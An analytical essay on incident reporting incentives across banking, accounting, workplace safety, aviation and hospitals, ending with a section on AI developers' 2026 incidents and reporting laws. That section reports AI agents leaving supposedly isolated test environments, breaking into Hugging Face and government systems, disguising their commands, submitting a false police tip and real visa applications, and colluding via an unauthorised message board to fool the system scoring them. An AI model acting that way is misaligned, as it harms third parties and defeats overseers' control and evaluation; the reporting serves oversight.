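Banks could more easily file useful reports if they knew which earlier ones had helped. GAO has found that even FinCEN gets only limited data from law enforcement about which reports were useful, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. In Leveson's terms, the bank is a controller without feedback. The authorities tell it when it fails to file a report that mattered, but they seldom tell it when a report it filed was of no use.

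### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to reduce low-value reports. Under the guidance, a transaction near the $10,000 limit does not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the limit. Banks also need not document every decision not to file. A bank that has to justify each report it doesn't file may find it easier to file one.

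In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a larger change, which is not yet final. Its draft rule would judge banks on whether their anti-money-laundering programmes are effective rather than on technical compliance. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), a bank that has properly set up its programme would face certain enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in running it. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some actions. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

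If examiners follow the rule, it would lower the expected penalty for missing an unremarkable transaction. In Takáts's model, that penalty leads banks to report everything. But the rule would not change the reporting requirements, as Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* points out. It also would not charge banks for useless reports, so filing one would still usually be safer than not filing.

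FinCEN also continues to impose very large penalties. It imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, mostly on TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). These penalties were for violations far more serious than a single missed report, but a compliance officer may still conclude that it is better to file too many reports than too few.

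FinCEN has also asked for more reports where it expects them to be useful. Its order, in force until March 2027, requires money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border. When FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it dropped parts of California and Arizona and changed the coverage from whole counties to particular postal districts. This targeting adds far fewer irrelevant reports than a lower nationwide limit would.

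Banks might drop useful reports along with useless ones, so a fall in the number of reports would not show that the reforms had worked. FinCEN could learn more by tracking how many investigations begin with a report, and how often investigators later find laundering that a bank had seen and chosen not to report.

### When admitting a weakness makes things worse

Banks file suspicious activity reports about their customers, and filing protects the bank. Companies that report on their own accounts, however, may have to reveal their own failings. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate and to disclose any serious weakness. For example, a company might have to disclose that one employee can both approve a payment and record it.

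Companies sometimes find errors in accounts they have already published and issue a corrected version, called a restatement. Restatements give researchers a late but fairly independent check on disclosure, because they can reveal weaknesses that a company had never admitted. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose restated errors came from weak controls. Fewer than half had acknowledged the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time.

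One reason may be that companies did not benefit from disclosing their weaknesses. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, compared companies that had disclosed weaknesses before restating their accounts with companies that admitted them only after announcing a restatement. They found no evidence that the late disclosers were more likely to be penalised. The companies that had disclosed earlier were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors. There was weaker evidence that they were also more likely to be sanctioned by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies.

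Rice and colleagues suggest that a manager who reported the weak payment controls can't easily claim later not to have known about them, while one who said the controls were fine can still plead ignorance. They think this may explain why most restatements come from companies that had previously said their controls were effective.

The result doesn't prove that hiding a weakness is the better strategy. Companies that disclosed may have had worse problems, which would have led to more lawsuits anyway. The study also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate their accounts. Suppose 100 companies disclose weaknesses, 20 of them later restate and 10 of those are sued. Another 100 hide their weaknesses, and because fewer fix them, 60 restate and 18 of those are sued. Companies that disclosed are then sued more often among those that restate (50% compared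 with 30%), but less often overall (10% compared with 18%).

A manager deciding what to disclose may still pay more attention to the lawsuits than to the companies where nothing happened. The researchers want stricter enforcement against companies that fail to disclose, though they concede in an American Accounting Association release that this would be difficult because judging a control involves so much discretion. Takáts, by contrast, thought that heavy penalties under Sarbanes-Oxley could lead auditors to flag so many transactions as important that investors would miss the truly important ones.

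Regulators can reduce both problems by punishing deliberate concealment rather than honest misjudgement. In July 2026 the Swedish bank Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information during an inquiry. According to Morrison Foerster, the regulator penalised the bank for its lack of candour, not for the failures in its controls against money laundering. OSHA's fines for incomplete injury logs worked the same way.

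Lawmakers could also protect companies that disclose problems, as NASA's system protects pilots. They could stop courts from treating an earlier disclosure as proof that managers knew about the problem. But investors who had lost money would have reason to object, as the families of crash victims object to immunity after an accident. With that protection, a company could also disclose a weakness for years without fixing it.

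### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors also issue warnings, and can issue more than anyone acts on. Silicon Valley Bank in California had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

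The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work that April under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings (formal demands to fix a weakness), about three times as many as similar banks. The review blamed the bank's managers, but also found that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. It attributed these failures partly to looser rules for banks of that size and a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive. On this reading, the Fed had enough warnings and needed to make the bank act on them.

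Later Fed leaders, including Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, argued instead that supervisors had paid too much attention to processes and paperwork and too little to the material risks that destroyed the bank. If they are right, a long list of findings is part of the problem, because it takes up managers' and supervisors' time and makes an urgent warning look routine.

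The number of findings is consistent with either explanation. Bowman's argument is stronger if most of the 31 concerned matters such as governance and documentation. If several concerned interest rates or the risk of a sudden withdrawal, supervisors had identified the right dangers, which supports Barr's emphasis on follow-through. Both explanations could also be true, since a supervisor with 31 outstanding demands may find it harder to insist on the few that matter most.

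One detail in the review shows that process and material risk can be hard to separate. When the bank's model showed that it was taking too much interest rate risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions, which reduced the measured risk but not the real one. An examiner could easily dismiss a poorly documented model change as paperwork, but this one concealed one of the dangers that brought down the bank.

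The Fed has since moved towards Bowman's view. In November 2025 it published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to get distracted by procedures and documentation. In July 2026 it proposed rules on money laundering, in line with FinCEN's, under which it would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. That proposal was not final as of late October 2026.

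Fewer findings should make each one harder for a bank to ignore, but examiners may also drop small findings that would have led them to a large problem. The Fed can't tell which effect is larger from the number of open findings, because that number should fall either way. Bank failures are too rare to settle the matter quickly, so the Fed would need to look at banks that lost a lot of money and check whether its examiners had noticed the cause beforehand, whether they had made it a formal finding, and how long the bank took to respond.

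## Whether fewer reported incidents mean fewer disasters

A shorter list of findings at a bank or a lower injury count on a building site can be a good sign or a bad one. Dekker and Pitzer treat a low count as a danger sign. They reject the old premise that minor incidents and fatal accidents share causes, so that preventing the minor ones prevents deaths. They cite the Macondo blowout, which followed years of good injury figures, and two statistical studies, neither of which shows quite what they say it does. In their summary, Finnish construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher death rates, and passengers run a greater risk on airlines that report fewer incidents.

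### Injuries and deaths in Finland

*Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) examined construction and manufacturing in Finland from 1977 to 1991. Death rates tended to be higher when non-fatal accidents were less frequent, but the relationship was statistically significant only in construction. Dekker and Pitzer give the correlation as −0.82, where −1 means the two rates moved in exactly opposite directions and 0 means they had no consistent relationship.

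The study used figures for whole industries, so the correlation describes different years in Finnish construction, not different sites. A comparison of years can point the opposite way from a comparison of sites. In this invented example, half the workers are at well-run sites and half at badly run ones:

| | Recorded injuries per 1,000 workers | Deaths per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Boom year, well-run sites | 60 | 8 |
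| Boom year, badly run sites | 100 | 12 |
| Slump year, well-run sites | 40 | 11 |
| Slump year, badly run sites | 70 | 16 |

Within each year, the sites with fewer recorded injuries also have fewer deaths. But between the boom and the slump, average recorded injuries across all sites fall from 80 to 55, while average deaths rise from 10 to 13.5. A researcher who had only the yearly averages could wrongly conclude that sites with fewer injuries have more deaths.

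Long-term trends can also produce a strong correlation between unrelated things. If a straight-line trend explains 82% of the variation in each of two rates, and one rises while the other falls, their correlation will be −0.82 even if their deviations from those trends are uncorrelated. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this, because it treats 15 consecutive years as 15 independent observations.

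However, across Finnish work as a whole, the accident rate halved between 1980 and 1996 and fatal accidents followed the same pattern, according to *Statistics 2005-2006* by SAK, a Finnish trade union confederation. Trends could explain the result only if the two rates moved in opposite directions in construction.

Booms and slumps in construction are a more likely explanation. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that the industry's death rate rose as the volume of building fell. If the rate of recorded injuries fell along with building, the two rates would have moved in opposite directions without either affecting the other.

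### Why injury counts fall in a recession

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, give a reason why recorded injuries might fall in a slump. A worker who strains his back but can carry on has to decide whether to tell his employer. He may get time off to recover, but he may also fear that the firm will pick him first when it next cuts jobs. In their model, he reports the injury if

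compensation for the injury > value of a job with a clean record − value of the same job after a report

When unemployment is high, a worker who could lose his job for reporting an injury has more to lose, so he keeps quiet about more of his injuries. He will still report a severe injury, because the compensation is larger and he could hardly hide it.

A rival explanation is that work really is safer in a recession, because people work shorter hours at a slower pace and employers take on fewer inexperienced staff. If so, deaths should fall too. Boone and van Ours compared the two explanations using data from 16 mostly rich countries. Non-fatal accident rates fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accident rates did not. Working hours and changes in employment had no effect on the accident rate. They concluded that workers were most likely reporting fewer accidents when unemployment was high,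 and advised safety auditors to encourage them to report minor accidents at those times. Deaths are much rarer than injuries, though, so a modest effect on them would have been harder to detect.

A later study, *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011), followed individual workers through Austrian records that link them to their firms. Workers who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later, and workers reported fewer moderate accidents when dismissals at their firm seemed likely. Firms may have dismissed some of them for other reasons, but the fear of losing a job after reporting an accident looks realistic. *Workplace accidents and workplace safety* (Palali and van Ours, 2017) makes a similar argument about under-reporting in the European Union.

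Finnish accident records may be less prone to underreporting than most. Construction Industry RT's *In a coffee table discussion, Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie* (2024) describes an insurance system that now records occupational accidents comprehensively, which is rare internationally. A worker can still decide not to claim for a minor injury such as a sprained wrist.

Fear of dismissal would explain why recorded injuries in Finland fell in a slump, but not why the death rate rose. Builders short of money may have spent less on safety, or the work that continued may have been more dangerous. Saloniemi and Oksanen thought their results supported the idea, close to Dekker and Pitzer's view, that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. But they also warned that the number of non-fatal accidents depends partly on how people produce the statistics.

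Other countries have seen the opposite. Kim and Park's *Business Cycle and Occupational Accidents* cites Italian research in which the fatal injury rate rose sharply during postwar reconstruction, when there was plenty of building work. The Finnish result is therefore a good reason not to use injury counts to predict deaths, but it doesn't show that a site with few injuries is dangerous.

### Ten airlines are too few

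The airline study is by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Alexander Wang, and appeared as the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the chance that a passenger who chose one of an airline's flights at random would die on it:

death risk per flight = (sum of the shares of passengers killed on each flight) ÷ (number of flights)

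Barnett and Wang compared passengers' risk of death with each major American airline's rate of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996. The risk is based on a sum to which each crash adds the fraction of its passengers killed, so a crash that kills everyone adds 1 and one that kills a fifth adds 0.2.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
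| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more recorded trouble tended to have a lower death risk. But the correlations are weak, and the study reports no significance test for them. It covered airlines with revenue of more than $1 billion a year, probably about ten of them. With ten airlines, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to reach the usual standard of significance, and a result of −0.34 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.80 to 0.37. That result would not be significant even with 30 airlines.

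In his talk *Up Where We Belong?*, Barnett (1997) pointed out that the count of non-fatal events became a worse guide to death risk as he removed the minor ones. That pattern could easily be chance, but the way the study sorted accidents may also have contributed to it. Suppose two equally safe airlines each have four serious accidents, and by bad luck passengers die in one of the first airline's. That accident is left out of the non-fatal count, so the first airline has three non-fatal accidents and some deaths, while the second has four and no deaths. The correlation between non-fatal accidents and deaths is then negative, even though neither airline is safer. This matters most for serious accidents because they are rare, and removing one event from a count of four changes it far more than removing one from a count of 400.

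Barnett and Wang also found that luck could account for the differences in death risk between airlines. From 1987 to 1996, the country's long-established national airlines, known as trunklines, had 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights. USAir accounted for more than half of the total when each accident is weighted by the share of passengers killed. But if all the trunklines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one of them would have done as badly as USAir. USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other trunklines' in the previous decade, and the airline had no passenger deaths between January 1997 and February 2000.

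If luck largely decides which airlines have deaths, hardly anything will correlate with an airline's death record. This is a problem for both Dekker and Pitzer and Barnett and Wang, who found no positive correlation between non-fatal events and deaths and concluded that such events do not help measure an airline's current safety. Suppose incident rates have a correlation of 0.5 with airlines' underlying risk, but that risk explains only 10% of the variation in their death records. The correlation between incidents and recorded deaths would then be only about 0.16 (0.5 × √0.1), and with ten airlines, chance could easily make it negative.

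They also cite major US domestic airlines, where the rate of reported incidents and accidents doubled from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s while the death risk per flight fell by about two-thirds. So a rising rate of reports need not mean rising danger. But as in Finland, the two figures could have changed for separate reasons, such as fuller reporting and better aircraft.

Barnett and Wang wanted safety staff to learn whatever they could from every incident and so prevent similar ones. They objected only to using the number of incidents as a score, and did not claim that incidents protect passengers.

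### Drug errors on eight nursing units

Hospital units are easier to compare than airlines, because drug errors are common and outsiders can look for them. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units at two American teaching hospitals. Investigators detected more errors in units whose members thought better of their nurse manager, although Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer errors.

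Over six months, medical investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. The rate of errors that had harmed patients or could have done so ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a questionnaire about their unit. Units with higher error rates tended to get better ratings from staff for the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and for the unit's performance (0.76), and sicker patients did not explain the pattern.

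Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to discuss their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. The manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential, while in the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

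The most useful test separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them:

| How investigators learned of the error | Correlation with nurse manager's coaching |
|---|---|
| Voluntary report only | 0.79 |
| Chart review as well | 0.31 (not significant) |

If well-led units simply made more mistakes, errors found in the charts should have correlated with good leadership about as strongly as reported errors did. The correlation was weaker in the charts (0.31, against 0.79 in the reports), which suggests that much of the difference between units lay in what staff were willing to tell the investigators. But with only eight units, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance. Staff also wrote the charts, so the charts were not a fully independent measure of errors.

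Edmondson's study is good evidence that a high error count can come from a unit where staff discuss errors openly, but she did not claim that such units made fewer errors. She wrote that actual and detected errors were "confounded inextricably" in her data. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, leaders who encourage staff to discuss errors can greatly reduce mistakes in the long run. That is plausible, but her study compared units and did not follow them long enough to test this.

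### A larger comparison in England

In Howell and colleagues' study of nearly 150 English hospital trusts, reporting rates had almost no relationship with risk-adjusted death rates (a correlation of −0.01). They had expected safer hospitals to report more incidents, because their staff would be more used to reporting and learning from them. With that many trusts, a true correlation stronger than about 0.17 in either direction is unlikely, so hospitals with few reports probably don't have much higher or lower death rates than others. The airline study was too small to rule out much.

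A correlation near zero doesn't mean that reports are unrelated to safety. A hospital with twice as many incidents as its neighbour would file the same number of reports if it reported half as large a share of them. If dangerous hospitals also tend to discourage reporting, the two effects could cancel out. The death rate is also a crude measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between a hospital's adjusted death rate and the proportion of its deaths that were avoidable.

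Their paper's detailed results do not support its summary, which says that hospitals with more incident reports faced fewer legal claims. Such a link would have supported the view that reporting helps. The correlation between total reports and claims per bed was −0.15 and not significant (p = 0.12), and the evidence for it was even weaker after the researchers allowed for other differences between hospitals (p = 0.49). The only significant result was in the opposite direction, as hospitals with more claims per bed filed more reports of incidents that had harmed patients. These hospitals may have harmed more patients, or their staff may have been more careful to report harm when they expected a claim.

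### Company hotlines and lawsuits

The best evidence that companies with more reports can have less trouble comes from internal hotlines, which employees use to report theft, harassment, safety problems or false accounting. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and less costly major lawsuits.

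The differences were modest. The researchers described an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their hotlines, a typical difference between companies.

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
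| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Lawsuits and fines are useful measures because they come from outside the company, so it can't lower their number just by recording less. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, but they should have faced more if a high number of reports mainly meant a lot of misconduct. The 2018 version also found no sign that employees at companies with active hotlines made more complaints to regulators.

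But some companies may have both busy hotlines and few lawsuits because they are well run. Companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. In Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right*, Welch said that larger and more profitable firms have more to spend on governance. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. Every company in the sample had bought a system, so the study can't show what happens at companies without one.

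Fewer lawsuits also don't necessarily mean less misconduct. A company that hears about harassment early might stop it, or might settle quietly with the victim before she sues, and either would reduce the number of lawsuits. Most lawsuits concern ordinary misconduct, so even a clear benefit from hotlines would be weak evidence that they prevent explosions or crashes.

### What a change in the count can show

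None of these studies establishes that a low count is dangerous in itself. A manager who sees the number of reports fall therefore has no reason to panic or to celebrate without another source of information. A change in the record combines two other changes:

change in recorded incidents = change in true incidents × change in capture rate

In the earlier example, recorded incidents fell from 300 to 120, or to 40% of their previous level, after the plant introduced penalties. If an independent count of incidents fell to 80% of its previous level, the share of incidents that were recorded must have halved, because 80% × 50% = 40%.

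The independent count can be incomplete, as long as it catches about the same share of incidents before and after. In *Work injury trends during the last three decades in the construction industry*, Lander, Nielsen and Lauritsen (2016) used data on 23,464 work-related injuries treated at an emergency department between 1980 and 2010. Many injured builders never go to hospital, but if the proportion who do stays roughly constant, hospital figures can show whether injuries are rising or falling. A recession could change that proportion too, if workers avoid the hospital to hide injuries from their employer.

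| Recorded incidents | Independent count | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls by the same proportion | Prevention |
| Fall | Does not change | People are reporting or noticing fewer incidents |
| Fall | Falls by less | Some of both |
| Rise | Does not change | Better reporting or detection |
| Rise | Rises by the same proportion | More incidents |

Matching individual incidents across records gives a more direct answer. Federal inspectors did this when they asked American hospitals whether they had recorded each case of harm found in patients' files. Matching can also give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. Suppose a building company's log lists 300 injuries, a hospital treats 200 injured workers from the same sites, and 60 of those also appear in the log. The log then contains 30% of the hospital's cases. If it contains 30% of all injuries, there were about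 1,000. But severe injuries are more likely to appear on both lists, so the log probably contains less than 30% of all injuries, and the total is probably higher than 1,000.

Comparing minor injuries with deaths, as Boone and van Ours did, is easier but less conclusive. If recorded sprains fall by half and deaths stay the same, workers may be hiding sprains, or the company may have bought better gloves, which prevent sprains but not falls from a roof. Asking injured workers or checking hospital records would help to show which explanation is right.

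To test Dekker and Pitzer's claim about construction sites, researchers would need deaths and recorded injuries for each site, and an independent count of injuries. Morantz's study of coal mines, in which the safer union mines recorded more injuries, came closer to such a test than the Finnish study because it compared workplaces.

Such a test would also have to be large. Suppose sites with few reports have 10 deaths a year per 100,000 workers and sites with many reports have 5. Researchers would need about 70 deaths, or roughly 900,000 worker-years split equally between the groups, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A national safety agency could collect that much data, but most companies could not. Refinery explosions are far rarer, so a refinery would have to test its incident reports against earlier steps towards an explosion, such as an overfilled tower. A working level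 gauge records overfilling whether or not an operator reports it.

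## Incident reporting by AI developers

AI developers can log almost everything their models do, but someone has to read the logs. In 2026, models from several American developers got into other organisations' computer systems during training or tests, and in some cases the developer took months to notice. These models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, such as running commands and visiting websites.

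### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

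Other cases soon followed. The Medicare in the table is Australia's public health insurance scheme, not the American one.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others heard | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | Government told on 10 September | OpenAI |
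| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | After the Hugging Face breach | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | A press report |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police told on 7 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic agents submit 20 visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic |

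Some of these events began with human mistakes. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at a security company, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that helped run its tests left machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. The executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and puts the real number at more than 80. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of events that developers report, because his higher figure is based partly on the developers' reports and one report can cover several events.

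Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did. A Russian news report, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, says the research lab Transluce also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI. But most victims are not watching for such incidents. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their records, marked as spam, but learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

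### Late discovery and late disclosure

A delay in reporting an incident does not prove that the developer feared punishment, because it includes the time taken to discover the incident as well as the time taken to report it once discovered. Fear mostly affects the time between discovery and reporting.

Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One of those pages was a police site for tips about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip. The dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) show that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic may have spent those nine days confirming the facts, finding the right contact or taking legal advice, but almost 90% of the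 delay came before it discovered the tip.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. The company became aware of the breach sometime in August, so it knew for between 10 and 40 of those days. Google looks worse because it confirmed Gemini's breaches only after a press report, about four months after they happened. But we don't know when Google found out, so we can't tell whether it was slow to detect the breaches or to disclose them.

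Discovering an incident late does not prove that a developer acted in good faith. A developer that would rather not know about its incidents can spend less on looking for them, and outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from an honest failure of monitoring.

### What developers have to report

The table compares the main legal duties. The New York figures are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

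| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
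| Maximum fine for silence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports.

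California's list of "critical safety incidents" is narrower than the name suggests. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months. These summaries are confidential, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Danish aviation incident reports had no such exemption in 1997, and their number halved.

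California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. Some of the agents had disguised the commands they ran, but California's SB 53 counts deception as reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI did notify the EU, but Kara points out that EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to routinely share the lessons with other developers.

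The New York law also applies only to the largest developers. Lawmakers planned to adopt California's revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when somebody is in imminent danger. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

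None of these laws fines a developer just for having an incident. But an honest report may reveal that the company broke another duty, such as the EU's requirement to reduce serious risks or California's requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks. The American fines for failing to report are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so a manager who fears that an incident will scare off customers or investors has more to lose from publicity than from the fine.

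California's deadline would have done little to shorten the longest delays, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says the Act does not define "discover". If the law had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have met the deadline with six days to spare, even though 81 days had passed since the event. To shorten such a delay, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report the incidents they find.

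### Federal rules

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force named after the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, said that developers must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). The task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the original Axios report, mentions no method of checking compliance and no penalty for ignoring the requirement.

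The head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after President Trump set it up on 4 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A separate bill from Congressman Nathaniel Moran would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, a company could send an early report and add to it later, so it would not have to wait until it understood everything.

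Three federal agencies, NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), also published voluntary practices on 16 October. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, so many control incidents would be called near misses in aviation. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and may voluntarily report near misses to the government.

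These definitions would cover the visa applications, which fell far below the California threshold. Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. All the applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. But a model that looks for a live system when its practice system breaks could do much more damage with a payment form.

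By late 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies had agreed to share information about certain vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with one another through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It was unclear at the time how they were using the agreement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### Protection for employees

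An engineer may know about an incident that managers would prefer to keep quiet. California bars developers from retaliating when employees who assess or manage critical safety risks disclose a catastrophic danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting, and employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that retaliation played a part, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Illinois also protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act.

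These protections help against concealment, but they could not have shortened the 72 days when apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip. Unlike just culture, they mainly protect people who reveal what their company has done wrong. Suppose a technician realises that she left a test machine connected to the internet and that a model used it to visit an outside website. That is unlikely to be a catastrophic danger, so the Californian law may not protect her when she reports it. Even if it does, the company could still discipline her for the mistake if it could show that it would have done so anyway. Whether she feels safe telling her manager therefore depends mostly on the company's policy. Her position is also much closer than the company's to that of a pilot or an air traffic controller.

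### What outsiders learned

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face breach. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. METR took no payment for the work and published the results on 26 August.

More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), the agents were working together to fool the system that scored their performance, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

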